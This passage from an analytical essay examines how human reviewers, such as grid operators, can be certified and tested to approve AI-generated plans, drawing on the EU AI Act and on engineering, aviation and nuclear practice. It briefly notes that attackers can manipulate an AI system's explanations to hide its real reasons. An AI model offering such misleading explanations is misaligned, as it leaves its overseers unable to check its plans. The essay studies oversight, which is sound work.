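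A reviewer may fully understand a harmful plan and still approve it. Payan and colleagues acknowledge that a good score shows that someone knows enough to check a piece of work, but not that they have checked it or that the work is correct. In the malaria study in Nairobi, a quiz tested whether volunteers understood what would happen to them. Kenya's medicines regulator and ethics committees in Kenya and Oxford separately decided whether the study should go ahead.

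Testing also takes time, and a short limit makes the result less reliable. Payan and colleagues allowed 15 minutes per paper. In three attempts, participants ran out of time on their own papers, and their scores averaged 10.4 out of 100. If an operator has ten minutes before the batteries at a substation run down, three questions about the most dangerous steps would probably show more about the operator's understanding than ten rushed answers.

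### When nobody can write the test

Suppose the operator, the engineers on call and a second AI system all try to write questions about the new-principle plan, and none of them can say what a correct answer would be. The plan may still be sound, but nobody in the control room can review it.

If nobody can write a question about the method today, no earlier licensing examination can have tested it, so the operator's certificate is no evidence that they understand it. A defender of the substitution argument therefore can't rely on certification to show this understanding when a test is impossible.

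People can often write questions about some steps and not others, which at least shows them where their understanding ends. If everyone can explain the battery but nobody can explain how the lines are protected, the company knows which specialist to call. It could also accept a slower restoration and ask the AI system for a plan that uses only methods its staff can question. Some open-source programmers already insist on something similar. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), one reviewer said that a mostly AI-generated change isn't ready for review if no human can explain or maintain it.

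If waiting for a specialist or a different plan during a blackout would clearly be worse, the company may reasonably carry out a plan that its software has checked but nobody understands. It should record that it relied on the software and the AI system, because an operator's signature would falsely suggest that the operator had reviewed the plan.

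## What a certificate for reviewers of AI plans would have to certify

The certificates discussed so far are for people who run a machine or treat patients. Their holders had trouble with novel events, but that doesn't prove that a certificate designed for people who review an AI system's plans would fail too.

Such a certificate would have the large advantage that examiners could prepare the examination in advance, whereas somebody has to write a plan-specific test while the plan is waiting. An examiner can spend weeks on one examination plan, have several specialists look for its flaws, run it through a simulator and try it out on other operators, then use it to test hundreds of candidates. There is also some reason to think that people can learn to work out unfamiliar plans, since about half an hour of varied practice prepared nine pilots in ten to land with a combination of faults they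 had never met. If an examination could measure this skill, a company would have good grounds for trusting the candidates who did best with a new plan.

### Experts in the task and experts in AI failures

The certifier first has to decide which competence to examine. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes experts in the task, such as doctors or judges, from people trained to detect AI failures, who need not know the field. In a hospital, doctors might check what an AI system concludes about each patient, while an *oversight expert* monitors how well the system works across all patients.

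In the grid example, the certified operator is the *task expert*. The oversight expert might be an engineer who knows how the planning system was built and has followed its plans for months, and who could notice different things from the operator.

| Version of the plan | What the task expert could see | What the oversight expert could see |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Whether the parallel line can carry the load | Whether the system has up-to-date information about the storm damage |
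| Recombined | How long the battery can supply the town | That the system usually assumes every step will finish on time |
| New-principle | That the voltage starts far lower than in any drill | That the automatic checks don't cover protection relays |

In the recombined version, the operator can do the arithmetic but may not think to do it. The oversight expert knows that the system ignores delays and would ask about a late join, but may be unable to judge the answer. In the new-principle version, the operator knows that lines always need protection, and the oversight expert knows that the software doesn't check for it. Together they could work out that they need to ask what disconnects a faulty line while the voltage rises, though they might still need a specialist to answer.

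Task experts don't automatically know how to oversee an AI system. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked each one individually, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as learning where the AI was weak and checking there. These were small workshops on interface design, so they are weak evidence of how many errors experts catch. But an operator who reviewed a restoration plan the same way, one step at a time, would find nothing wrong with the recombined version.

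Gaube and colleagues conclude that overseers increasingly need to understand how AI models behave and what kinds of error they make. A certifier could demand both kinds of expertise from one person, which would require long training, or certify two people who review plans together. Two reviewers would need a clear division of work. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example and found a risk that responsibility would get lost between the two official overseers.

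### An examination in working out unfamiliar plans

Suppose a regulator wants to certify grid operators as reviewers. Candidates receive a series of plans for restoring power, each with the AI system's explanation, and may use any tools they would have on shift. The equipment, order and timing vary so much that nobody can prepare for a particular plan. Many of the plans are sound, but others contain a planted flaw, such as a demand forecast that is too low or a connection between two parts of the grid that is unsafe if made late.

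Some flawed plans should come with a convincing explanation. Ditz and colleagues note that attackers can manipulate an AI system's explanations to hide the real reasons for its decisions, and even an honest explanation can leave out the main danger.

Candidates can approve a plan, reject it and name the flaw, or refer it to someone else and state what they could not follow. The points might work like this:

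| Candidate's answer | If the plan is sound | If the plan is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +10 | −80 |
| Reject and name a flaw | −10 | +10 for the right flaw |
| Refer, stating what is unclear | +1 | +1 |

A candidate who is 90% sure that a plan is sound can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 point for approving it, the same as for referring it. Below 90%, referring has the higher expected score. This threshold matches the earlier blackout example, in which rejecting a plan lost two hours and carrying out a bad one lost twenty. For plans that could destroy large transformers, the examiners could raise the penalty to 800 points, and approving would have the higher expected score only above about 99%. A candidate who referred every plan would earn one point each time and fail.

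The total score alone would not be enough, because it mixes skill with caution. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a *signal detection* task, in which a person has to pick out signs of trouble among ordinary events. The usual measure of skill in such tasks is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of flawed plans that a candidate stops, *F* is the share of sound plans they stop, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An operator who stops 80% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones has a *d′* of 2.12. Another who stops 95% and 35% has a *d′* of 2.03. The second operator catches more flaws almost entirely by being more cautious, and would cause many more delays.

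The certificate would have to expire quickly, perhaps after six months, and each renewal exam would have to use new plans. Between exams, the company could slip flawed plans into reviewers' ordinary work, with a lock that prevents anyone from carrying them out. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

### How far it would support the substitution argument

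This examination would probably help self-knowledge the most of the four premises. Operators rarely find out that they approved a plan without understanding it, because most such plans work anyway. In the examination they would find out within days, and could learn when to distrust their sense that they understand a plan. It is uncertain whether they could still do this with plans of a different kind.

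Coverage would improve for plans that rearrange known principles, since candidates would practise looking for how steps depend on each other, but much less for plans that rely on principles the candidates were never taught. Prediction would also improve because the examination would have candidates judge plans, as they do at work. But an operator's score would still be the same for every plan.

The examination would do least to ensure that reviewers use their competence on the job. Ditz and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, power to intervene, control over one's own actions, and the right intentions. An examination can test knowledge, but it can't ensure that the operator is rested on the night of a blackout or that the employer lets them reject a plan. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs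 quickly. Planting test plans during ordinary shifts would help, because operators could never be sure that the plan in front of them was genuine.

Suppose, for illustration, that operators understand 95% of the plans they examine and stop 30% of those they don't understand. They then approve 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% of examined plans without understanding them. If a certificate raised the rates from 95% and 30% to 97% and 60%, that share would fall to 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2%, about a third of what it was. But if operators also approve one plan in ten without examining it, the share of all plans they approve without understanding would fall only from 13.2% to 11.1%.

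### Examining a job that keeps changing

Licensing examinations start from a list of the job's tasks, but the tasks involved in reviewing AI plans differ by field. Someone who can find the weak point in a restoration plan may not be able to find it in a plan for a chemical plant, so each field would need its own task analysis and its own examination plans.

The AI systems also change faster than examiners can prepare examinations. If an examination takes 18 months to prepare, as it can for a reactor, and the company replaces its planning system every six months, the examination will cover a system three versions out of date. A planner that used to ignore delays may now allow for them but make a different mistake.

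Aviation's type ratings suggest a partial solution. A regulator could issue a general certificate for reviewing restoration plans and a shorter-lived rating for each planning system. The rating would cover the system's errors in tests, what its automatic checks leave out and what the latest update changed. This would keep the examination for each update short. Somebody would still have to decide whether an update was big enough to require new training, and the 737 MAX shows how badly that decision can go when the company making it wants to avoid the cost of training.

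Examiners would also have to agree on what a correct review is. A flaw such as an empty battery is easy to mark, but it is harder to say whether an operator should have rejected a plan that restored a factory before a suburb, or one that left little reserve in the battery. The examiners could have several specialists judge every plan independently and keep only the plans on which the specialists agree. But this would discard many of the hardest plans, and operators will meet similar ones in the control room.

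Examination plans may also be too easy because examiners, like the writers of plan-specific tests, can include only flaws that somebody has already noticed. They could use old AI plans whose flaws were discovered later, but only if companies kept records of such plans and were willing to share them.

Candidates also know that some of the plans in an examination are flawed. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who catches nearly every flawed plan in an examination full of them may therefore miss a much larger share on shift, where almost every plan is sound.

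An examination in which flaws are rare would have to be very long. To be 95% confident that a candidate catches at least nine flaws in ten, examiners need to see the candidate catch 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If a third of the plans are flawed and each takes twenty minutes to review, the candidate would have to review 87 plans, which takes 29 hours. If one plan in a hundred is flawed, the candidate would have to review 2,900 plans, which takes nearly a thousand hours. Examiners could get that many reviews only by planting test plans in the candidate's ordinary work over years.

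### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than most laws to regulating reviewers, but it contains no examination of this kind. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must deliver it in a form that enables overseers to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

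- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These duties concern the system as a whole. An operator could have the kind of understanding Article 14 asks for, such as knowing that a planning system handles batteries badly, and still not understand tonight's plan.

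The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It names no examination or credential, and doesn't require anyone to check that the overseer understands a particular output before acting on it. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and someone who checked them might notice an operator who approves every plan within seconds.

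Article 14(5) is the closest the Act comes to requiring a check on each decision. It covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The two people have to check the match, but nobody has to test whether they understand how the system produced it.

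A second reviewer can still help a great deal. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors independently will together catch 96%. But a second reviewer doesn't help with an error that neither has learned to recognise, such as the missing relay protection if both are conventionally trained operators.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and hiring. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design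 changes significantly, but public authorities must make the systems they use comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation relaxed the Act's rule on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A certificate, by contrast, is meant to establish that one person has reached a certain level.

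Article 14 might not even cover the grid planner. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that AI for electricity supply counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the company using it is an officially designated critical entity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a tool as high-risk if it detects anomalies and supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It does not classify a tool that warns operators of a coming outage, so that they can switch loads in time, as high-risk, because the tool only adds to their options. A company could describe a restoration planner either way, though a planner whose plans might black out a hospital seems closer to the first example.

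### Proving that an overseer is competent

Even where the Act applies, authorities will struggle to tell whether overseers can do what it expects of them. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 sets a standard of capability, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the company appointed and trained someone. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of compliance with Article 26. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. The Commission is due to publish guidelines on both articles, which might supply such a standard.

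The Act is more precise about organisations that assess AI systems before they go on sale. The 2026 regulation introduced a list of codes for types of product, biometric system and underlying technology, so that each organisation's approval states which systems it is competent to assess. Regulators could adapt this idea for individual reviewers by listing on each certificate the fields and planning systems it covers.

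Bauer proposes a promise of compensation as an alternative to examinations. In his model, a provider can credibly vouch for human oversight only by promising to pay if the oversight fails. The payment has to be large enough to compensate the client, but small enough for the provider to afford and for a court to enforce. This could work for a faulty tax return, but the damage from a long regional blackout could exceed what a software company could pay, so the promise would be worth little in the cases that matter most.

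Some professional bodies already certify people who work on AI oversight. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit credential to people who hold an auditing qualification. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, examines candidates on how AI works, which laws and standards apply to it, and how organisations should govern its development and use.

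Both examinations use multiple-choice questions, and neither certifies that the holder can approve or reject plans in a particular field. They could give an oversight expert useful background, but a grid company that wanted certified reviewers would still have to write the restoration plans, plant flaws in them and find specialists who agree on the answers.

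## Requiring both a qualified reviewer and an understood plan

Engineers, airline captains and reactor operators all earn their licences in advance, but for some or all of their work they must also know the particular job before they approve it or carry it out.

### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer who takes responsibility for a plan puts a personal seal on it. Engineers may work only in areas where they are competent, and may seal a plan only if they were in *responsible charge* of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' position statement *Responsible Charge* defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. Oregon's administrative rule *Responsible Charge* lists acts that show it, such as choosing the method, reviewing calculations and correcting errors.

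The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) applies the rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Engineers should not use AI on a project unless they are already competent to do the work themselves. They must fully understand what the AI produces and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions and reproduce the result without AI.

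A conventionally trained grid operator could probably meet this standard for the recombined plan, with some effort, because they know every method in it, but they could not meet it for the new-principle plan. NSPE's definition is even stricter. Reviewing a document after someone else has prepared it does not count as responsible charge, and that is what most people who approve AI plans do. To meet NSPE's definition, an operator would have to direct the work while the AI system was drafting the plan, for example by setting the demand forecast and the battery reserve.

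An engineer in responsible charge has a duty to understand the work, but nobody has to test that understanding before the engineer seals it. North Carolina relies on records instead. NCDOT's *Ethics Program* (2026), training material from the state's transportation department, warns engineers that they bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) reports 114 dead and at least 186 injured, while NIST (2011), the federal standards institute, reports 113 dead.

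The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways, and each walkway rested on the rods at six connections of its own. The steel fabricator found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods. The upper set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the lower set would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

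The change doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections. The two walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds. If that weight was evenly spread, each of those connections would have carried about 12,000 pounds in the original design and about 24,000 after the change, not counting the weight of people on the walkways. Federal investigators found that the connections as first designed had 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required, and that the connections as built had 31%.

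The engineering firm's project engineer, Daniel Duncan, held a licence, and so did his supervisor, Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. Duncan approved the switch from one set of rods to two without the necessary calculations. When a technician at the firm asked him about the change and the strength of the rods, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, but nobody made one.

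The firm had another chance when part of the lobby's roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid it to check the design of the whole lobby, and it reported that the walkways were satisfactory, though it had checked only the roof steel. The Missouri licensing board later revoked both men's licences, and the court upheld the decision.

The use premise of the substitution argument failed here. Duncan had never designed a similar system, but he could have compared the two arrangements with little more than a sketch of where each walkway hangs, which he never made. A colleague could have asked him how much weight each fourth-floor connection would carry after the change, and how much it could carry. To answer the first question, he would have had to notice that the load had doubled. Answering the second would also have exposed the older error, which was that the connections were too weak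 even before the change.

The colleague would have needed to see the calculation, because Duncan also assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound. A reviewer's statement that they have checked a plan cannot replace an answer that somebody else can check.

*The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) points to an earlier mistake. Duncan testified that he meant the fabricator to design the connections, but his drawings made them look finished. The fabricator assumed Duncan had designed them, so neither did. The same could happen if an AI system left a detail for the operator to settle and the operator assumed it was already settled.

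### Airports that require extra preparation

An airline captain's type rating shows that the captain can fly a particular model of aircraft, but not that they know the mountains around a particular runway. Airlines must give captains current information about the places they fly to, under eCFR's *Pilot in command qualification*. eCFR's *Pilot in command airport qualification* adds a requirement for airports that the FAA designates as special because of their terrain, obstructions or complicated approaches. Before flying to one, the captain must have studied the airport in approved pictures within the past twelve months, or one of the two pilots must have landed and taken off there in that time.

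The requirement for special preparation at an airport does not apply if the clouds are high enough and visibility is at least three miles. A grid company could similarly let an operator approve a plan with only a certificate when the battery has ample reserve, and also require a test when the reserve is small.

*AMC & GM to Part-ORO* (2022), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), defines three categories of airport. An airport belongs in category A only if it meets every condition on a list, including a straight-in approach no steeper than 3.5 degrees to each runway that the airline expects to land on. Captains need a briefing before flying to a category B airport, though they may brief themselves. For category C, they must also visit the airport as an observer or practise in a simulator.

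These rules ensure that a captain has seen the relevant information, but they don't require anyone to ask the captain questions about it. That may be enough for an airport, because the terrain stays the same and one visit can prepare a captain for a year of flights. An AI system's plan may be used only once, so its reviewer can't rely on earlier experience with it.

### Briefings before rare operations

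Nuclear plants take extra precautions before *infrequently performed tests or evolutions*. In the industry, an evolution is a planned operation, such as an unusual shutdown. *Problems with "Infrequently Performed Tests" at Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes crews rehearsing in a simulator, reviewing the procedure in a classroom and meeting their supervisors just before they start. The US Department of Energy's guidance, *Infrequently Performed Tests or Evolutions* (1993), says briefings should cover what could go wrong and what to do about it.

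In March 2003, a crew at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey had to shut down the reactor while a steam valve was stuck partly open. The usual fast shutdown might have cooled the reactor vessel too quickly, so the plant wrote a procedure for a slow one. The procedure required the crew to shut the reactor down at once after any unexpected plant response or rise in power.

Both happened twice within about a quarter of an hour, and the crew carried on each time. In the second case, another valve suddenly opened, cold water flowed into the reactor and power rose from 6.5% to 13.5%. The event did little harm. An industry report, *Reactivity Events During Performance of an Infrequently Performed Test or Evolution* (2003), found that the crew did not know the criteria for stopping. Managers had ordered simulator training, but the crew spent the session helping to develop the procedure and never practised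 the final version. The briefing also left out the criteria.

These operators knew how to shut down a reactor in an emergency, but they didn't know one fact about that night's procedure. A supervisor could have discovered this by asking each of them what would make them stop.

Rehearsal does not always help either. In February 2011, operators at the Millstone plant in Connecticut practised a turbine test several times in the simulator and had colleagues assigned to check their actions. During the real test, one operator pressed the button to increase the turbine's load instead of the one to decrease it, then pressed it three more times. Reactor power rose from 88% to 96%, according to the NRC. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding, with Assessment Follow-Up* (2011) adds that a senior operator raised the automatic shutdown limits four times as the power climbed, thinking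 the changes were minor fluctuations. Another licensed senior operator, who was assigned to oversee the test, did not intervene.

Lochbaum notes that nobody made a mistake in the rehearsals, so the checkers never had one to catch. He suggests having workers deliberately reach for the wrong switch. Testing reviewers with an altered version of an AI plan serves the same purpose.

Such failures are easier to count than the accidents that briefings prevent, and Lochbaum believes the precautions have reduced errors overall.

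| | What the licence shows | What the specific preparation adds | What happens before the work goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Competence in engineering | Control over this job and full knowledge of it | The engineer seals the plan, without a test |
| Airline captain | Ability to fly this type of aircraft | Knowledge of this airport | A recent visit, approved pictures or a briefing |
| Reactor crew | Ability to run this plant | Knowledge of this operation and when to stop it | A briefing and often a rehearsal, which may reveal gaps |

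### How a certificate and a test combine

A plan-specific test would require the reviewer to show that they understood the plan, which these professions usually do not require. The test would still give some wrong results, and how strongly a pass indicates understanding depends on who takes it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of reviewers who understand a plan pass a test on it, as do 20% of those who don't. Suppose also that 40% of certified reviewers understand a novel plan, compared with 10% of uncertified ones. Out of 100 certified reviewers, 40 understand the plan, and 36 of them pass. Of the 60 who don't, 12 pass. So 36 of the 48 who pass, or 75%, understand the plan.

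| Who takes the test | Understand the plan | Pass and understand, out of 100 | Pass without understanding, out of 100 | Share of those passing who understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified reviewers, novel plan | 40% | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Uncertified reviewers, novel plan | 10% | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| Certified reviewers, routine plan | 90% | 81 | 2 | 98% |

A certified reviewer has a 40% chance of understanding the novel plan, and an uncertified reviewer who passes the test has a 33% chance. A certified reviewer who passes has a 75% chance. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a reviewer understands by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the result depends heavily on the odds before the test. A pass raises the odds from 2:3 to 3:1 for certified reviewers, but only from 1:9 to 1:2 for uncertified reviewers.

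A better certificate therefore makes the test more useful. If varied training raised the share of certified reviewers who understand the novel plan from 40% to 70%, then 91% of those who passed the test would understand it. With the original certificate, reaching 95% would require a test that passes only about one in thirty of the reviewers who don't understand the plan, and a few questions are unlikely to be that accurate.

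For the routine plan, the test raises the share of reviewers who understand the plan from 90% to 98%. It stops eight of the ten who don't understand it but also fails nine who do, so slightly more than half of those who fail understand the plan. On the novel plan, only four of the 52 reviewers who fail understand it, so a failure there should be taken seriously.

These figures assume that the test works equally well for everyone. Certified reviewers who don't understand a plan may know enough of the vocabulary to give plausible answers. If 40% of them passed instead of 20%, the chance that a reviewer who passed on the novel plan understood it would fall from 75% to 60%. Failing more reviewers who do understand the plan has little effect on that chance. If only 80% of them passed, roughly the rate that Payan and colleagues estimated for authors questioned about their own papers, it would fall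 from 75% to 73%.

### Testing only the novel plans

Since the test is more useful for novel plans, a company could save time by testing reviewers only on those. Suppose that 10 of every 100 plans are novel and each test takes three hours of staff time, including writing the questions and marking the answers. Testing reviewers on every plan would take 300 hours. If the company instead flags plans that look novel, it might correctly flag eight of the ten novel plans and mistakenly flag nine routine ones. Testing reviewers on those 17 plans would take 51 hours, and the company would rely on the certificate alone for the two novel plans it missed.

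With the same invented rates as before, and assuming a plan does not go ahead if its reviewer fails, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Hours of testing per 100 plans | Novel plans approved without understanding | Routine plans approved without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate only | 0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Certificate, plus a test on flagged plans | 51 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Certificate, plus a test on every plan | 300 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

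The flag removes most misunderstood approvals of novel plans, and more than half of those that remain come from the two plans it missed. It removes almost none of the misunderstood approvals of routine plans, which are so common that they now account for about four in five of all misunderstood approvals.

Whether testing only the flagged plans is acceptable depends on how often each kind of plan has a serious flaw. Suppose one novel plan in ten has one, compared with one routine plan in a hundred, because people have used and corrected the routine methods for years. Testing only the flagged plans would then take 17% of the hours needed to test every plan, and would prevent about 71% as many approvals of flawed plans that reviewers misunderstood. If routine plans had serious flaws as often as novel ones, the 71% would fall to 38%.

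A company that tests reviewers only on novel plans therefore needs evidence that its AI system's routine plans are reliable. It should probably also test reviewers on some routine plans whose failure would be disastrous. The Missouri court held that the care an engineer owes is proportional to the harm the design could do, and a restoration plan that supplies a hospital could do great harm even if its steps are familiar.

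The company would also need to know how many novel plans go unflagged. It could pick a few unflagged plans at random and have a specialist judge whether they are novel. In the example, two of the 83 unflagged plans are novel, so a random sample of five would have only about a 12% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the audit over ten batches of 100 plans would raise that chance to about 71%, so small audits would take a long time to reveal a bad flag.

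Three hours is far too long during a blackout. A flag would still help the company choose which plans to spend its few available minutes on, especially if it has prepared questions about the methods involved.

### Who decides that a plan is novel

The people who wrote a plan are badly placed to decide whether it needs further review. At Hope Creek, the person who screened the new procedure for safety problems and a second reviewer from the operations department had both helped to write it. The procedure allowed manual pressure control while the reactor was running, which put two operators in control of the reactor's power at once. Neither reviewer recognised this danger. They flagged no problem, so the procedure never went to the plant's review committee, which had seen only an early version of the plan that used automatic control. An AI system that labels its own plans would be in a similar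 position, because it would not call a plan novel on account of a dependence it had overlooked while planning.

Reviewers can notice things the planner missed, but they are poor judges of what they don't understand. They may also have reason to avoid a test they could fail.

A company knows more than a regulator about what its operators have practised, but it also pays for the tests. Boeing had a financial reason to treat the changes in the 737 MAX as minor. European airlines face a milder version of this conflict, since they grade airports themselves and pay for any simulator sessions. EASA limits their discretion by publishing the grading criteria. Airlines must also put an airport in category C if the authority responsible for it requires pilots to visit it or practise in a simulator.

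In the United States, the FAA itself keeps the list of special airports. In July 2023, *Update to the Special Pilot-In-Command Qualification Airports List* (2023) added San Bernardino in California because of its mountains and complex airspace. A regulator could not list AI plans this way, because a new plan may exist for only a few minutes before someone must approve it. Instead, the regulator could list methods that always require a test, such as raising the voltage from zero.

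Such a list would still miss the recombined plan, but a rule modelled on the European category A could catch it. An airport counts as simple only if it meets every condition. Similarly, a company could count a plan as routine only if the operator had practised each method in it and each pair of steps that depend on each other. Software could look for steps that share a battery, a line or a deadline and compare them with the operator's training records. In the recombined plan, it would find that the town's supply depends on joining the islands before the battery runs flat, and that no drill had included this.

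The rule would flag many harmless plans, and each would take three hours. It would also miss any dependence that does not appear in the plan's data. But the company could adjust the rule as evidence came in, and an outsider could check whether the company had followed it.

It also matters who can remove a flag. The technician at the Hyatt's engineering firm raised the right question about the rods, but the engineer whose decision he questioned dismissed it. A company could let anyone flag a plan, including the reviewer and the AI system, but allow only someone who neither wrote the plan nor gains from its approval to remove the flag.

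### When certified reviewers fail the test

A certified reviewer who still fails after rereading the plan may be the wrong person for it, so a company might try a second reviewer and then a third. This is reasonable if the first reviewer had an unusual gap in their knowledge. But if the plan is hard for everyone with the same training, each failure is evidence that the next reviewer will not understand it either. Suppose that after two failures the company lowers its estimate of the share of certified reviewers who understand the plan from 40% to 10%. If the third reviewer passes, there is only a 33% chance that they understand it, the same as for an uncertified reviewer. A company that keeps trying reviewers until one passes will eventually get an approval, but that approval may be very weak evidence that the reviewer understood the plan.

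The simplest alternative is to reject the plan and use a familiar method. This is usually right when delay does little harm, but it isn't always safe. At Hope Creek, staff chose the slow shutdown because the familiar one risked cooling the reactor too fast and would have closed valves that normally let the plant remove heat. The company has to compare the misunderstood plan with the best option its staff do understand, including that option's dangers.

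Asking the AI system for a simpler plan may preserve most of the benefit. In the recombined plan, the difficulty comes from the deadline for joining the islands. If the battery supplied only half the town at first, the load would be 20 megawatts and the battery would last five hours instead of two and a half. The islands could then join as much as three and a half hours late. Half the town would wait longer for power, but the operator would have much less to work out and much more time to correct a mistake.

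A company can also split a plan between reviewers. North Carolina lets two or more professionals certify the same work if each notes beside the seal which subject they are certifying. For the new-principle plan, an inverter specialist could review the slow rise in voltage, a protection engineer could review the relays, and the certified operator could review which customers come first. If each reviewer independently had a 90% chance of understanding their part, there would be a 73% chance that all three understood their parts. If each also passed the test, that chance would rise to about 93%.

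Neither figure covers how the parts depend on each other. The Hyatt's connections were weak partly because the engineer and the fabricator each left them to the other. So somebody has to be responsible for the points where one reviewer's part meets another's, and that person should be tested on them. Otherwise, a protection engineer might confirm that the relays work at normal voltage, and the inverter specialist might confirm that the voltage rises smoothly, but neither might consider whether the relays work while it is rising.

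Splitting the plan by time helps only if the company can stop safely between the stages. In the recombined plan, the last safe stopping point comes just before the battery starts powering the town, so one reviewer should understand everything from then until the islands have joined.

If the plan cannot be made simpler or divided, the company could look for a machine-checked guarantee, meaning a proof or complete calculation that a stated property holds in every case covered by a model. For the version of the plan that supplies half the town, software might show that no connected customer loses power if the islands join up to two hours late. Instead of following every step, the reviewer then needs to know what is guaranteed and under which assumptions, such as a full battery and a load of no more than 20 megawatts. The company can test the reviewer on these assumptions and on what the operator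 should do if one turns out to be false.

Like any automatic check, the guarantee covers only what someone thought to include. For the new-principle plan, an engineer would have to require that some device can disconnect a faulty line at every voltage, and the model would have to represent how relays behave at low voltage.

Some engineers would not accept this solution for their own work. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement. In North Carolina, an engineer could use a machine-checked guarantee as evidence that a design made by an AI system was sound, but would still have to be able to produce the design without AI before sealing it.
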